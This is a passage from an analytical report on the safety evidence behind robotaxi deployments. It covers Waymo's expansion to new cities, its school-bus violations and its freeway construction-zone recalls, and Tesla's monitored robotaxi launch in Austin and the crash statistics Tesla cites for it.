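Jang then measured how similar cities are in street layout, population and past crashes, and used this to predict crash rates for places with no local record. The 95 percent range was 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.1 to 8.3 for Boston, and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The middle estimates, around one per million, look too low given that no existing city had a rate below 2.9. The wide ranges are more informative, because they show how little data from four cities can tell us about a fifth. Jang calculated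 that it would take about twelve cities to show reliably that this measure of similarity improves the predictions.

Waymo said that its cities had no appreciable snowfall in the data through 2025, so neither its crash record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Public rides began in September in Denver, which has snowy winters. A driverless record from Phoenix can't support winter service there, and Waymo would need separate evidence, such as supervised driving in snow. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, another new city, because its cars had trouble with flooding from heavy rain.

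### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, because children may be crossing. Between August and November 2025, the Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. A Waymo car also drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

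Waymo updated its software in November. The district reported further violations and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. In December Waymo filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars, and in January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation.

The 19 cases show that a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still repeatedly break a rule that protects children. None of them involved a collision, so the crash record does not include them. Waymo could have doubled its mileage in Phoenix and San Francisco and still found nothing in its injury figures, because the danger depends on a child stepping out at the wrong moment. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the district's count does not include mileage, so it does not show that Waymo's cars were worse than people.

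The fault may not have been limited to Austin. The recall covered cars across the fleet, and the fault may have been noticed in Austin because the district's buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass them. Waymo's cars share their software, so a good record in one city is evidence about how they will perform in the next, and a fault found in one city is likely to exist in the others. Each release also changes the software, which can introduce a new fault in a city where the cars have already passed their tests with specialists at the wheel.

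The new-city procedure should in principle catch this kind of error. A specialist who sees the car about to pass a stopped bus will take over, and engineers can replay the takeover. Waymo has not published how often specialists in Austin took over for this reason, or whether it staged encounters with school buses before removing them. In the same month as the software update, Waymo wrote that removing specialists had become "routine".

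### What Waymo publishes before a launch

Waymo says that it bases the decision to deploy on its safety framework and safety case, and it describes the hub as "retrospective validation". It does not claim that the crash record shows a car is ready for a new place. On that view, good results in earlier cities show that the process works, which gives some confidence in Waymo's next decision. The argument is reasonable, and each additional city with good results strengthens it.

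Yet the public sees little beyond crash figures from cities where Waymo already operates, such as Los Angeles. The November 2025 announcement for Miami and four other cities cited 11 times fewer serious-injury crashes, and the announcement for Denver, San Diego and Tampa cited 94 percent fewer. Neither included the supervised miles driven in each new city, the takeover rate, the local differences Waymo had found or the threshold the cars had to meet.

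Waymo did not need a regulator's approval to start service in most of the places it was expanding into. California was an exception. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported in August that Waymo needed a final approval before it could start in San Diego.

Waymo also cites an independent audit, which found that its remote assistance program follows industry best practices. The audit is useful evidence about remote assistance, but it didn't test how the cars drive. Residents of a new city would have evidence about their own streets if an auditor examined the city's takeovers and staged tests and published the findings before the specialists left.

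## Waymo on freeways, 2024–2026

The crash comparison that Waymo cites when it enters new cities excludes freeways, so it could not justify removing safety drivers from freeway trips. Waymo removed them from those trips separately, and much later than on other roads. Employees began riding on Phoenix freeways without a safety driver in January 2024, and members of the public began in November 2025. Waymo has since stopped freeway rides twice, in May and November 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into lanes closed for construction.

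### Why freeways came later

Staying off freeways made Waymo's service slow. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2023 race across the Phoenix area in which a Tesla covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes by taking Interstate 10. A Waymo car needed nearly 55 minutes on other roads.

Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as backup, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Everyday driving on freeways is fairly simple because they have no traffic lights and few pedestrians.

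One reason is speed. A car's stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes and *a* its deceleration. The table is based on an assumed delay of half a second and hard braking on a dry road, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 18 feet | 30 feet | 48 feet |
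| 45 mph | 33 feet | 97 feet | 130 feet |
| 65 mph | 48 feet | 202 feet | 250 feet |

At 65 miles per hour, a car needs almost twice as much distance to stop as it does at 45, the highest speed limit in Waymo's 2019 Chandler data. It therefore has to recognize a stopped truck or a row of cones from much farther away. It also carries about twice as much energy into a collision.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Are Hitting the Highway Sans Safety Drivers in Arizona* noted in January 2024 that a faulty robotaxi can stop fairly easily in a city. Stopping on a freeway can be dangerous, because a car stopped in its lane is an obstacle for drivers approaching at full speed, and some stretches have no usable shoulder.

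Waymo designed its cars to keep driving after a fault. *Waymo is hitting the highway*, a repost of a Verge article, describes a simulated test in which one of the car's two onboard computers loses all power. The backup takes over immediately and drives to the nearest exit. If that exit is two miles away, the car has to drive for nearly two minutes with no spare computer. This ability matters much more without a safety driver, who could have taken the wheel.

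Supervised miles also include few of the most dangerous events. Crashes are rarer per mile on freeways than on city streets, and a test fleet may drive a long way without encountering a wrong-way driver or a mattress in the road. Waymo therefore had to rely on staged tests and simulation for these events, as it had in Chandler. LAist interviewed a researcher who doubted that even a growing data set could cover every surprise on the road.

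### From employee rides to public rides

On January 8, 2024, Waymo announced rider-only freeway rides for its employees in *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing*. Waymo cited its years of driverless service on city streets and the "millions of miles" its trucks and cars had driven on freeways with a specialist present. It had also increased its freeway testing with passenger cars over the previous year. Arizona did not require separate approval for freeways, so Waymo could make the decision itself.

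The truck miles could show that Waymo's software could handle freeway traffic, but they were weaker evidence of how a passenger car would respond in an emergency. Waymo (2020) had explained that it used the same core algorithms in all its vehicles but tuned them for trucks and freeway driving. A loaded truck also brakes and changes lanes very differently from a Jaguar.

Waymo then waited 22 months before opening its freeway rides to the public. On Miami's city streets, about two months passed between its first driverless cars and its first public riders. During those 22 months, Waymo extended the freeway rides to San Francisco and Los Angeles and carried guests as well as employees. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the guests included journalists.

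Waymo began public freeway rides on November 12, 2025, in the Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that riders who had opted in to new features got access first and could ride at any hour. The cars used the same software as on city streets. Tesla at the time put its safety monitor in the driver's seat for highway trips. InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway* reported that the Waymo cars' top speed was the posted limit, up to 65 miles per hour in some areas, though they could exceed it for safety in extraordinary circumstances.

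By November 2026 Waymo had added Miami and Austin. In 2025 it had also named Atlanta as one of the next cities, but Atlanta still had no freeway rides a year later.

### Which of the evidence had numbers

Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites freeway driving with employees and guests, "comprehensive testing", operational preparation and work with safety officials as the basis for the public launch. Press reports added some detail about the tests, but Waymo's two announcements contained hardly any figures.

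| Evidence | What Waymo had done | Figures in its announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised driving | Driven trucks and cars on freeways with a specialist | "Millions of miles", with no split between trucks and cars and no takeover rate |
| Rides before the public launch | Carried employees and guests in three areas | "Millions of miles", with no count of crashes, unplanned stops or driverless miles |
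| Closed courses and simulation | Tested traffic maneuvers, system failures, crashes, and transitions between freeways and city streets | None |
| Work with highway police | Planned procedures with the California Highway Patrol and Arizona's Department of Public Safety | None |

Waymo's slow approach is a point in its favor, because it gave the company almost two years of experience running driverless cars on Phoenix freeways before the public launch. But neither announcement included an account of freeway contacts like the one Waymo published for Chandler in 2020, so outsiders had less to assess.

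None of the evidence Waymo described shows how often its cars handled a closed lane correctly, which turned out to be the most important figure.

### Thirteen entries into work zones

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign announcing a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo reported these events in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational measures to help its cars notice and respond to closures better.

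On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said its software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

That second cause resembles the fault in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Moving away from a hazard and pulling out of traffic after a side collision are both normally sensible, but either can be dangerous in the wrong situation. For example, a car avoiding merging traffic may move into the emptiest lane even though people are working there.

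Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it began behaving strangely near a merge. In a post that SFist (2026) quoted, he wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it, and that he felt "utterly helpless".

A specialist in the driver's seat could have prevented most of these entries, because closure signs and cones give an attentive driver several seconds of warning.

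Waymo did not fix the construction-zone problem beforehand, despite years of supervised freeway driving. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* pointed out that work zones are common on American freeways and concluded that the service had not been ready.

Waymo has not explained this, but its method of replaying takeovers may be one reason. In the 2020 version, Waymo counted a replay as harmful only if the simulated car touched something, and a car driving through an empty closed lane touches nothing. If Waymo judged its freeway takeovers mainly by simulated collisions, a specialist could have kept a car out of a work zone many times without the replays showing a serious problem. The faulty behavior might also have entered the software in a later release.

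### The June recall and the return to service

The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, and Waymo paused its freeway rides. On June 1, the Waymo Safety Board, which had approved the Chandler opening, asked for more information, and on June 8 it decided on a recall. The recall covered the 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that were capable of driverless freeway driving.

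Waymo had no finished remedy to describe when NHTSA received the first version of the filing on June 17. The amended version of July 2 lists these changes:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones;
- a higher priority for construction zones relative to other hazards;
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone;
- a better response to emergency vehicles in the same circumstances; and
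- operational changes to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff do more if a car enters one.

These changes address both causes Waymo had identified and include a backup for cars that enter a work zone anyway. But the filing contains no test results, so outsiders could not judge how well the changes worked.

Waymo began installing the software on June 16, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had it. Some freeway operations resumed on June 25, but public rides did not return until the end of July. According to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), they returned first in Phoenix, and Waymo said other areas would follow.

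In June, Philip Koopman had already criticized Waymo's approach in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, counting the work zones as the third problem on which a quick fix had failed. The April measures fit that description, since seven cars entered work zones within a month. Waymo took longer over the June recall and kept the public off freeways for about ten weeks, but the problem came back.

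### November 2026

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, usually because of a hazard ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass the police cars, briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

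Waymo later disclosed more entries into closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Four days after the Burlingame closure, Waymo's cars were therefore still driving on freeways without specialists and still entering closed lanes.

The California DMV restricted Waymo's permits on November 11, barring driverless driving on the state's freeways. It left the permits in place, whereas it had suspended Cruise's in 2023. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to both the deployment and driverless testing permits, so Waymo cannot send cars without a specialist onto California freeways even if they carry no riders.

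The order became public on November 17. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported the same day that Waymo had stopped freeway rides nationwide, although the order applied only in California.

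Waymo kept running its service on city streets. It also continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*). So on freeways, Waymo is back at the stage it was at before January 2024.

### Two more recalls

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the reasons:

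- **Closed freeway lanes.** In unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. Waymo was still working on a remedy.
- **Manual traffic control.** A Waymo car had a collision at an intersection after following an officer's directions, when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

Each recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Unlike the June recall, these recalls include the sixth generation of Waymo's system, which the Ojai uses. Replacing the older Jaguars would therefore not solve the closed-lane problem.

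As of November 30, Waymo still had no final fix for the closed-lane problem. Its interim measure was to keep the cars off freeways, which narrowed the operational design domain without improving the software. Earlier in the year, Waymo had also responded to floods by limiting where its cars could drive.

Waymo's fix for school buses is also in doubt. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the software update of late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

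### "Largely isolated incidents"

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident "did not involve any injuries or collisions" and that the events were "largely isolated incidents". In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter also quotes the company as saying that it took public feedback seriously. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 events behind the November closed-lane recall.

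None of the 11 entries led to a collision, but 11 are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If each entry were an independent trial, zero collisions in 11 would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision rate of almost one in four. The entries were probably not independent, because several happened on the same day, so the evidence is even weaker. The risk of injury depends largely on whether a worker is standing in the lane when the car arrives.

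"Isolated" is harder to assess because Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed correctly, and without that number neither Waymo nor its critics can establish how reliable the cars were. If the cars encountered 100,000 closures between late July and November, 11 entries would be a very low failure rate, perhaps lower than that of human drivers, who also drive into work zones. With only 1,000 closures, the rate would be about 1 percent, which would be alarming.

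The dates are evidence against calling the incidents "isolated". Thirteen cars entered work zones in April and May, but on only three days. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will often read it correctly, but Waymo's cars share their software, and seven of them drove between cones on one day.

Waymo's overall crash record does not show whether its cars handle work zones safely either. A fleet with few crashes can still fail at one task, as Waymo's did with school buses in Austin, and even a record that included freeways could hide such a failure. If Waymo's cars had caused ten more injury crashes through June 2026, all in work zones, the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would have fallen only from 82 to 81 percent.

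The crash record still matters, because if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall, keeping them off every road would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. But the DMV barred driverless cars only from the roads where the problem had occurred, and riders can still use them on city streets. Given 24 known entries in seven months, the restriction was proportionate even though nobody had been hurt.

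### Why the earlier fix was not enough

Groveman said the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of May 18. The DMV therefore objected both to the three cars near Burlingame and to the fact that Waymo's remedy had not kept a known hazard from recurring.

The number of entries supports that judgment. Waymo reported 13 in the six months between the start of public freeway rides and the May pause, or about two a month, and 11 in the three and a half months after the rides returned, or about three a month. Waymo's freeway mileage may have grown enough that the rate per mile fell, so the June software could have been an improvement, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

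The remedy also seems to have been too narrow for the incident on Interstate 280. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can start a traffic break anywhere on a freeway, even where there is no construction, so a car with the new software could still treat the patrol cars as slow traffic to pass.

Cones, closure signs, traffic breaks, an officer's hand signals and a school bus's stop sign all temporarily override the normal rules of the road. Waymo issued separate recalls for how its cars handled several of them. Fixing these failures one at a time may leave the next case uncovered. A more general test would check whether the cars follow temporary instructions in unfamiliar forms.

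### What Waymo must show before freeways reopen

The DMV wants Waymo to demonstrate that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The restriction stays in place until the agency has reviewed the corrective steps Waymo submits and accepts that they are effective. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. The publicly described conditions also don't set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests, so the agency will have to decide what "reliably" means.

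Waymo has better material for this task than it had before the public launch. It can replay the recorded entries with new software and check whether the car stays out of the closed lane, not only whether it hits something. It can also build closures on a test track with different arrangements of cones, signs, trucks and patrol cars, including some its engineers have not seen.

Supervised driving is also more informative about closures than about crashes, because closures are common and a specialist who takes over at one leaves a clear record of a possible failure. If Waymo's cars passed 3,000 varied closures in a row with no entry and no takeover, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. A fleet that meets many closures a day could collect that evidence in months. If Waymo published the number of closures its cars met along with the failures, outsiders could check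 the case for removing specialists from freeways before Waymo did so again.

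## Tesla's Austin launch with a monitor in the car, June 2025 to January 2026

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee, the safety monitor, in the seat beside it. A monitor rode on nearly every trip for the next seven months. Before the launch, most of the evidence Tesla had offered for its software came from private owners, who sit at the wheel and are responsible for the driving. The crashes from those seven months are the main public record of how the robotaxis drove before Tesla began giving rides without monitors.

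### A small start

The service began with about 10 Model Y SUVs in South Austin and a flat fare of $4.20, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. Juurikas (2025), in *Tesla robotaxi roundup*, put the service area at about 20 square miles. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, with limits in bad weather. According to Smart Cities Dive, some Texas lawmakers had asked Tesla to wait until a new state law on automated driving took effect in September, but Tesla went ahead.

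Riders needed an invitation. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the first riders were prominent Tesla-friendly influencers who had come to Austin for the launch. It also reported that Musk wanted only about a dozen cars at first to limit the risk. A small fleet was a sensible precaution, as it had been for Waymo in Chandler.

Tesla's early riders were fans of the company and probably not its most critical observers, but they could publish what they saw, unlike Waymo's early riders in Chandler. Several streamed their first trips, and one called the ride "smooth" in a video (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025)). Other videos appeared to show cars speeding, running red lights and driving in the wrong direction. Within two days of the launch, NHTSA confirmed that it had asked Tesla about them (newmobility.news' *Tesla's robotaxi service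 debut in Austin sparks safety concerns* (2025)).

Three weeks after the launch, Tesla enlarged its service area and raised the fare to $6.90. It still had only about 10 cars, according to *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025), and one rider complained of 20-minute waits.

### What the monitor could do

The monitor had no steering wheel or pedals, only buttons that made the car stop or pull over, as Electrek reported before the launch. In one case Futurism describes, a robotaxi was turning toward a drop-off point and did not recognize that a UPS truck was reversing into the same spot. The monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen, and the car stopped just short of the truck.

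Monitors also kept a hand on the button that normally opens the passenger door. The button did nothing when owners pressed it in their own cars while FSD was driving, so Tesla seems to have turned it into an emergency stop for the robotaxis. Aregay's *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion Tesla Has Added a Special* reported that Musk replied with laughing emojis to a supporter's video mocking the controversy, and did not explain the button.

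Stopping the car is enough to prevent many collisions. In July 2025, a robotaxi tried to enter a railroad crossing as a train approached, and the monitor stopped it until the train had passed. If the car had already been on the tracks, stopping would have left it in the train's path, whereas a driver could have accelerated clear.

| Situation | Monitor in the passenger seat | Driver |
|---|---|---|
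| The car is about to hit something ahead | Can stop it, if there is room | Can brake or steer around |
| The car drifts into the oncoming lane | Can stop it, perhaps still in that lane | Can steer back |
| The car has stopped on railroad tracks | Cannot move it | Can drive off |
| Another vehicle is closing in from behind | Cannot move out of its way | Can sometimes pull forward or aside |
| The car is stuck | Has to call remote staff or change seats | Can drive it away |

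In the last case, from August, a robotaxi carrying staff of Ark Invest, a Tesla shareholder, could not complete a left turn and got stuck in traffic. The monitor had to get out, walk around to the driver's seat and drive the rest of the way. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety* (2025) argued that Tesla had no reason except appearance to put the monitor in the passenger seat.

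Tesla may have put the monitor in the passenger seat to see how the car drives without steering corrections. A safety driver can make many small corrections that hide how the car would have driven, while a monitor who can only stop the car lets it finish almost every maneuver it starts. But having the monitor in the passenger seat also makes each ride riskier, and Tesla has not published how often monitors stopped the cars, so the public took on the extra risk without learning much from it.

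### Why monitors moved to the driver's seat for highways

On September 1, 2025, Tesla extended the service to highways and put the monitor behind the wheel for those trips. Tesla called this "a self-imposed cautious first step toward expanding to highways" in a post that ArenaEV quoted. Monitors stayed in the passenger seat on other trips.

Tesla's explanation is plausible, because the monitor's main control was to stop the car, which is dangerous in a highway lane.

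Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat* suggested another motive. The new Texas law, which set stricter requirements for driverless cars, took effect the same day, and putting a person at the wheel would arguably return the system to Level 2 and exempt it from those requirements. Tesla's later actions do not fit this explanation well. It did not move every monitor, as it would have done to avoid the law, and it kept reporting crashes to NHTSA as automated driving.

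### How the cars came under stricter crash reporting

Before the launch, Tesla had reported thousands of crashes involving its driver-assistance software, all as Level 2. It filed its first three reports of crashes involving an automated driving system for July 2025, the first full month of the Austin service (Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents*).

The Level 2 label became hard to defend once Tesla moved its employee out of the driver's seat, because a Level 2 system needs a driver and nobody in the Austin cars could steer. The monitor's presence did not justify the label either, since NHTSA classifies a prototype by the level of automation its maker intends it to reach. By that definition, even a robotaxi prototype with a Tesla employee at the wheel could be classified above Level 2. NHTSA had asked Tesla before the launch which level it would claim.

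The category determines how much the public can find out. If Tesla had kept the Level 2 label, it would have had to report at most three of the 15 crashes it eventually reported through January 2026: one that sent a monitor for medical evaluation, one with a pedicab and one with a motor scooter. The rest involved no hospital visit, no airbag deployment and no person outside a vehicle.

### What Tesla offered before the launch

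Tesla's main evidence was its customers' driving record. For the first quarter of 2025, it claimed one crash for every 7.44 million miles driven with its driver-assistance software on, compared with one for about every 700,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, presumably based his "10x safer" claim on these figures when he made it in July, after the launch.

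A Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2026) carried in May, found a basic error in the comparison. Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but the national figure covered crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation using only airbag crashes for both, Tesla's advantage fell from about ten times to about three. Tesla's figure also mixed FSD with Autopilot, an older system meant for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times safer, because other flaws remained.

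The FSD Community Tracker, which collects reports from volunteer owners who log each problem as they drive, gave a much less favorable figure. In July 2025 it showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles for the version that Tesla had released to owners shortly before the launch. The volunteers decide for themselves what is critical, and the Austin cars probably ran newer software. Still, Elias Martinez, who runs the tracker, told Hetzner that the robotaxis made similar mistakes, such as driving in the wrong lane.

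Tesla had also tested in Austin. By early May, its employees could hail rides there and in the San Francisco Bay Area in cars running FSD (Supervised). Tesla said these rides helped it develop the software, the app and its remote assistance, but it gave no mileage, takeover rate or passing standard for them.

A year later, former employees gave Reuters more detail. Tesla had filmed the Austin zone for months and had staff in Utah label its stop lights, signs and other features. Their department doubled to about 300 people in the six months before the launch. Screens in the office displayed FSD's miles between interventions, and one former employee said the number "would go up and down like the stock market". The former employees were unnamed and saw only the clips assigned to them, and the reporters did not see the footage. If their account is right, Tesla was tracking the most relevant figure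 but did not publish it.

Tesla needed less evidence for this step than Waymo did for running its vans in Chandler with no staff inside, because Tesla's cars still carried someone who could stop them. For a service of 10 cars, months of local preparation and a monitor may have been enough, and the record from Tesla owners' cars added little evidence.

### The regulator's questions

NHTSA wrote to Tesla on May 8, 2025, six weeks before the launch. It was already investigating FSD crashes in fog, sun glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, and wanted to know how the robotaxis would cope. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) contains nine groups of questions. Among other things, the agency asked Tesla to:

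- describe what the staff in the car and at a distance would do, and whether anyone could drive the cars remotely;
- define the operational design domain, and say what a car would do on leaving it;
- state the thresholds the cars had to meet with supervision and, separately, without it;
- give its current figures for disengagements and other interventions;
- explain whether it used a safety case, and name the people who decided that the system was ready; and
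- identify the source of any human crash data it used as a standard.

Full answers to these questions would have given outsiders more information than Waymo published before it removed its own safety drivers. The request for two sets of thresholds is especially useful because the answer would have shown whether Tesla had decided in advance what would justify removing the monitors.

Tesla had to answer by June 19, three days before the launch, or face possible fines. It could launch without NHTSA's approval of the answers. On July 1 the agency wrote again to ask for the size of the fleet and, as the headline of Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) indicates, a ride. Tesla responded in meetings at the end of July and requested confidentiality. NHTSA's questions were public, but the agency noted that no public version of Tesla's response was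 available.

### Tesla's case for its approach

Tesla's argument for its method is mostly about scale. Its cars rely on cameras and a neural network trained on recorded driving. They have no lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance directly. Waymo uses lidar along with cameras and radar. Musk argues that Tesla's approach makes the system cheaper and easier to expand, according to City AM's *Musk's robotaxi launch*. He told investors in January 2025 that Tesla had a "generalized AI solution" that did not need "high-precision maps of a locality". He had earlier called Waymo's local solutions "quite fragile".

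Tesla's customer fleet is an advantage because it encounters flooded roads, odd lane closures and stopped school buses far more often than a few thousand robotaxis would. Waymo had to issue recalls over such situations. By November 2025 owners had driven 6.4 billion miles with FSD, across the range of streets and weather that Americans drive in. Recordings of difficult situations are useful for training the software and building tests, but a separate test is needed to show that the software now handles them correctly.

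The preparation in Austin weakens the claim that Tesla doesn't need local work. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla had trained the software extensively on particular maneuvers on particular streets, and one said, "You can't get creative outside of that." Learning a city's streets before carrying passengers is good practice, and Waymo does it everywhere, so this is no reason to think the Austin cars were unsafe. But if the cars drove well in Austin partly because of that work, their record there is weaker evidence of how they would drive in Dallas or Houston, and the service will expand more slowly than Musk has suggested.

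Tesla's hardware was cheap, but Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, told City AM that the company would need "an army of remote operators" if FSD was not a big advance on what owners already had.

### The November safety report

On November 14, 2025, Tesla published a more detailed safety report on FSD (Supervised), a few weeks after Waymo's Tekedra Mawakana called on companies to release more data. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reported that North American owners using the system drove about 5 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor one. Tesla said this was seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, which implies a US average of roughly one every 700,000 miles.

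The comparison works like this:

1. **Count Tesla's crashes.** Cars send crash data to Tesla automatically. A collision is generally "major" if it sets off an airbag or a similar single-use device, and Tesla attributes it to FSD if the software was on at any time in the last five seconds.
2. **Estimate the national rate.** Tesla divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing.
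3. **Fill the gaps.** The federal data have no matching split between highways and other roads and no matching count of minor collisions. Tesla takes those proportions from its own cars when people drive them manually.

Tesla acknowledged that the method involves "necessary and unavoidable assumptions", and said it had chosen the tow-away data because they came closest to its own definition of a major collision. The new report improved the comparison by excluding Autopilot and separating highways from other roads, but it still compared airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. If that mismatch inflates the new figure by the same factor of about three, the sevenfold advantage shrinks to a little over twofold.

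The remaining difference could easily come from the cars and their drivers. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old, and many older vehicles lack automatic emergency braking. Drivers also choose when to turn on FSD and may avoid it in heavy traffic or poor visibility.

Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, therefore preferred to compare FSD with newer Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. In what appear to be the highway figures, FSD drove 8.9 million miles per major collision and the manually driven Teslas drove 5 million, a ratio of 1.8. Compared with the US highway average of 1.5 million, the ratio for FSD is 5.9. Tesla also called the comparison within its own fleet "most direct and statistically valid", although its publicity led with the larger number.

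Even 1.8 may be too high. The five-second limit leaves out a crash if the driver took control six seconds before it in response to something the software did. NHTSA's order uses a 30-second limit. Koopman also knew of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the car was too badly damaged to send any data. He concluded that a fair test might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous than manual driving, and that nobody could tell which from this report.

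### Why owners' miles say little about an empty car

Even a perfect version of the report would have compared a person driving alone with a person supervising software. That comparison suits an owner deciding whether to use FSD, but not a robotaxi with nobody on board, because it leaves out the crashes that owners prevented.

That omission could be very large. At one critical disengagement every 340 miles, owners would take over about 14,700 times for each major collision in Tesla's count. If one in 1,000 of those takeovers prevented a major collision, the software alone would have had nearly 16 such collisions in 5 million miles, or one every 320,000 miles, a rate more than twice Tesla's estimate for the US. If the share were one in 100,000, the software alone would have been almost as safe as the record suggests. Tesla could estimate the share by replaying takeovers, as Waymo did in Chandler,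 but it has not published such a study.

In early 2026 Tesla updated the figure to 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles (Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). With 830 collisions, the random error is only about 7 percent either way, but the larger sample has the same omission.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that FSD ran red lights or drove into oncoming traffic, faults that were not visible in the average. It had 18 complaints about red lights and six reports of crashes in which a Tesla using FSD ran a red light. Owners are supposed to catch such errors, but an empty car has nobody in it to do so.

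### One crash per 57,000 miles

The robotaxis' own record is much smaller but more relevant. Tesla reported nine crashes in Austin from July through November 2025, and a total of 14 by mid-January 2026. Reporters had to estimate the mileage themselves.

Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* used a chart in Tesla's fourth-quarter earnings report to estimate about 500,000 miles through November, or one crash every 55,000 miles. Later articles put the total for the same period at roughly 700,000 paid miles. According to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles*, Electrek extrapolated to an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, which with 14 crashes is about one every 57,000 miles.

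| Period | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through November, first reading | 9 | 500,000 | 56,000 |
| Through November, later reading | 9 | 700,000 | 78,000 |
| Through mid-January | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 |

The crash rate after November depends on how many miles the cars had driven by the end of that month. If the total was 700,000, they then had five crashes in about 100,000 miles, or one every 20,000, and the rate was rising sharply just as Tesla prepared to remove monitors. If it was 500,000, they had one crash every 60,000 miles and the rate had not changed. Tesla could settle this by publishing its monthly mileage.

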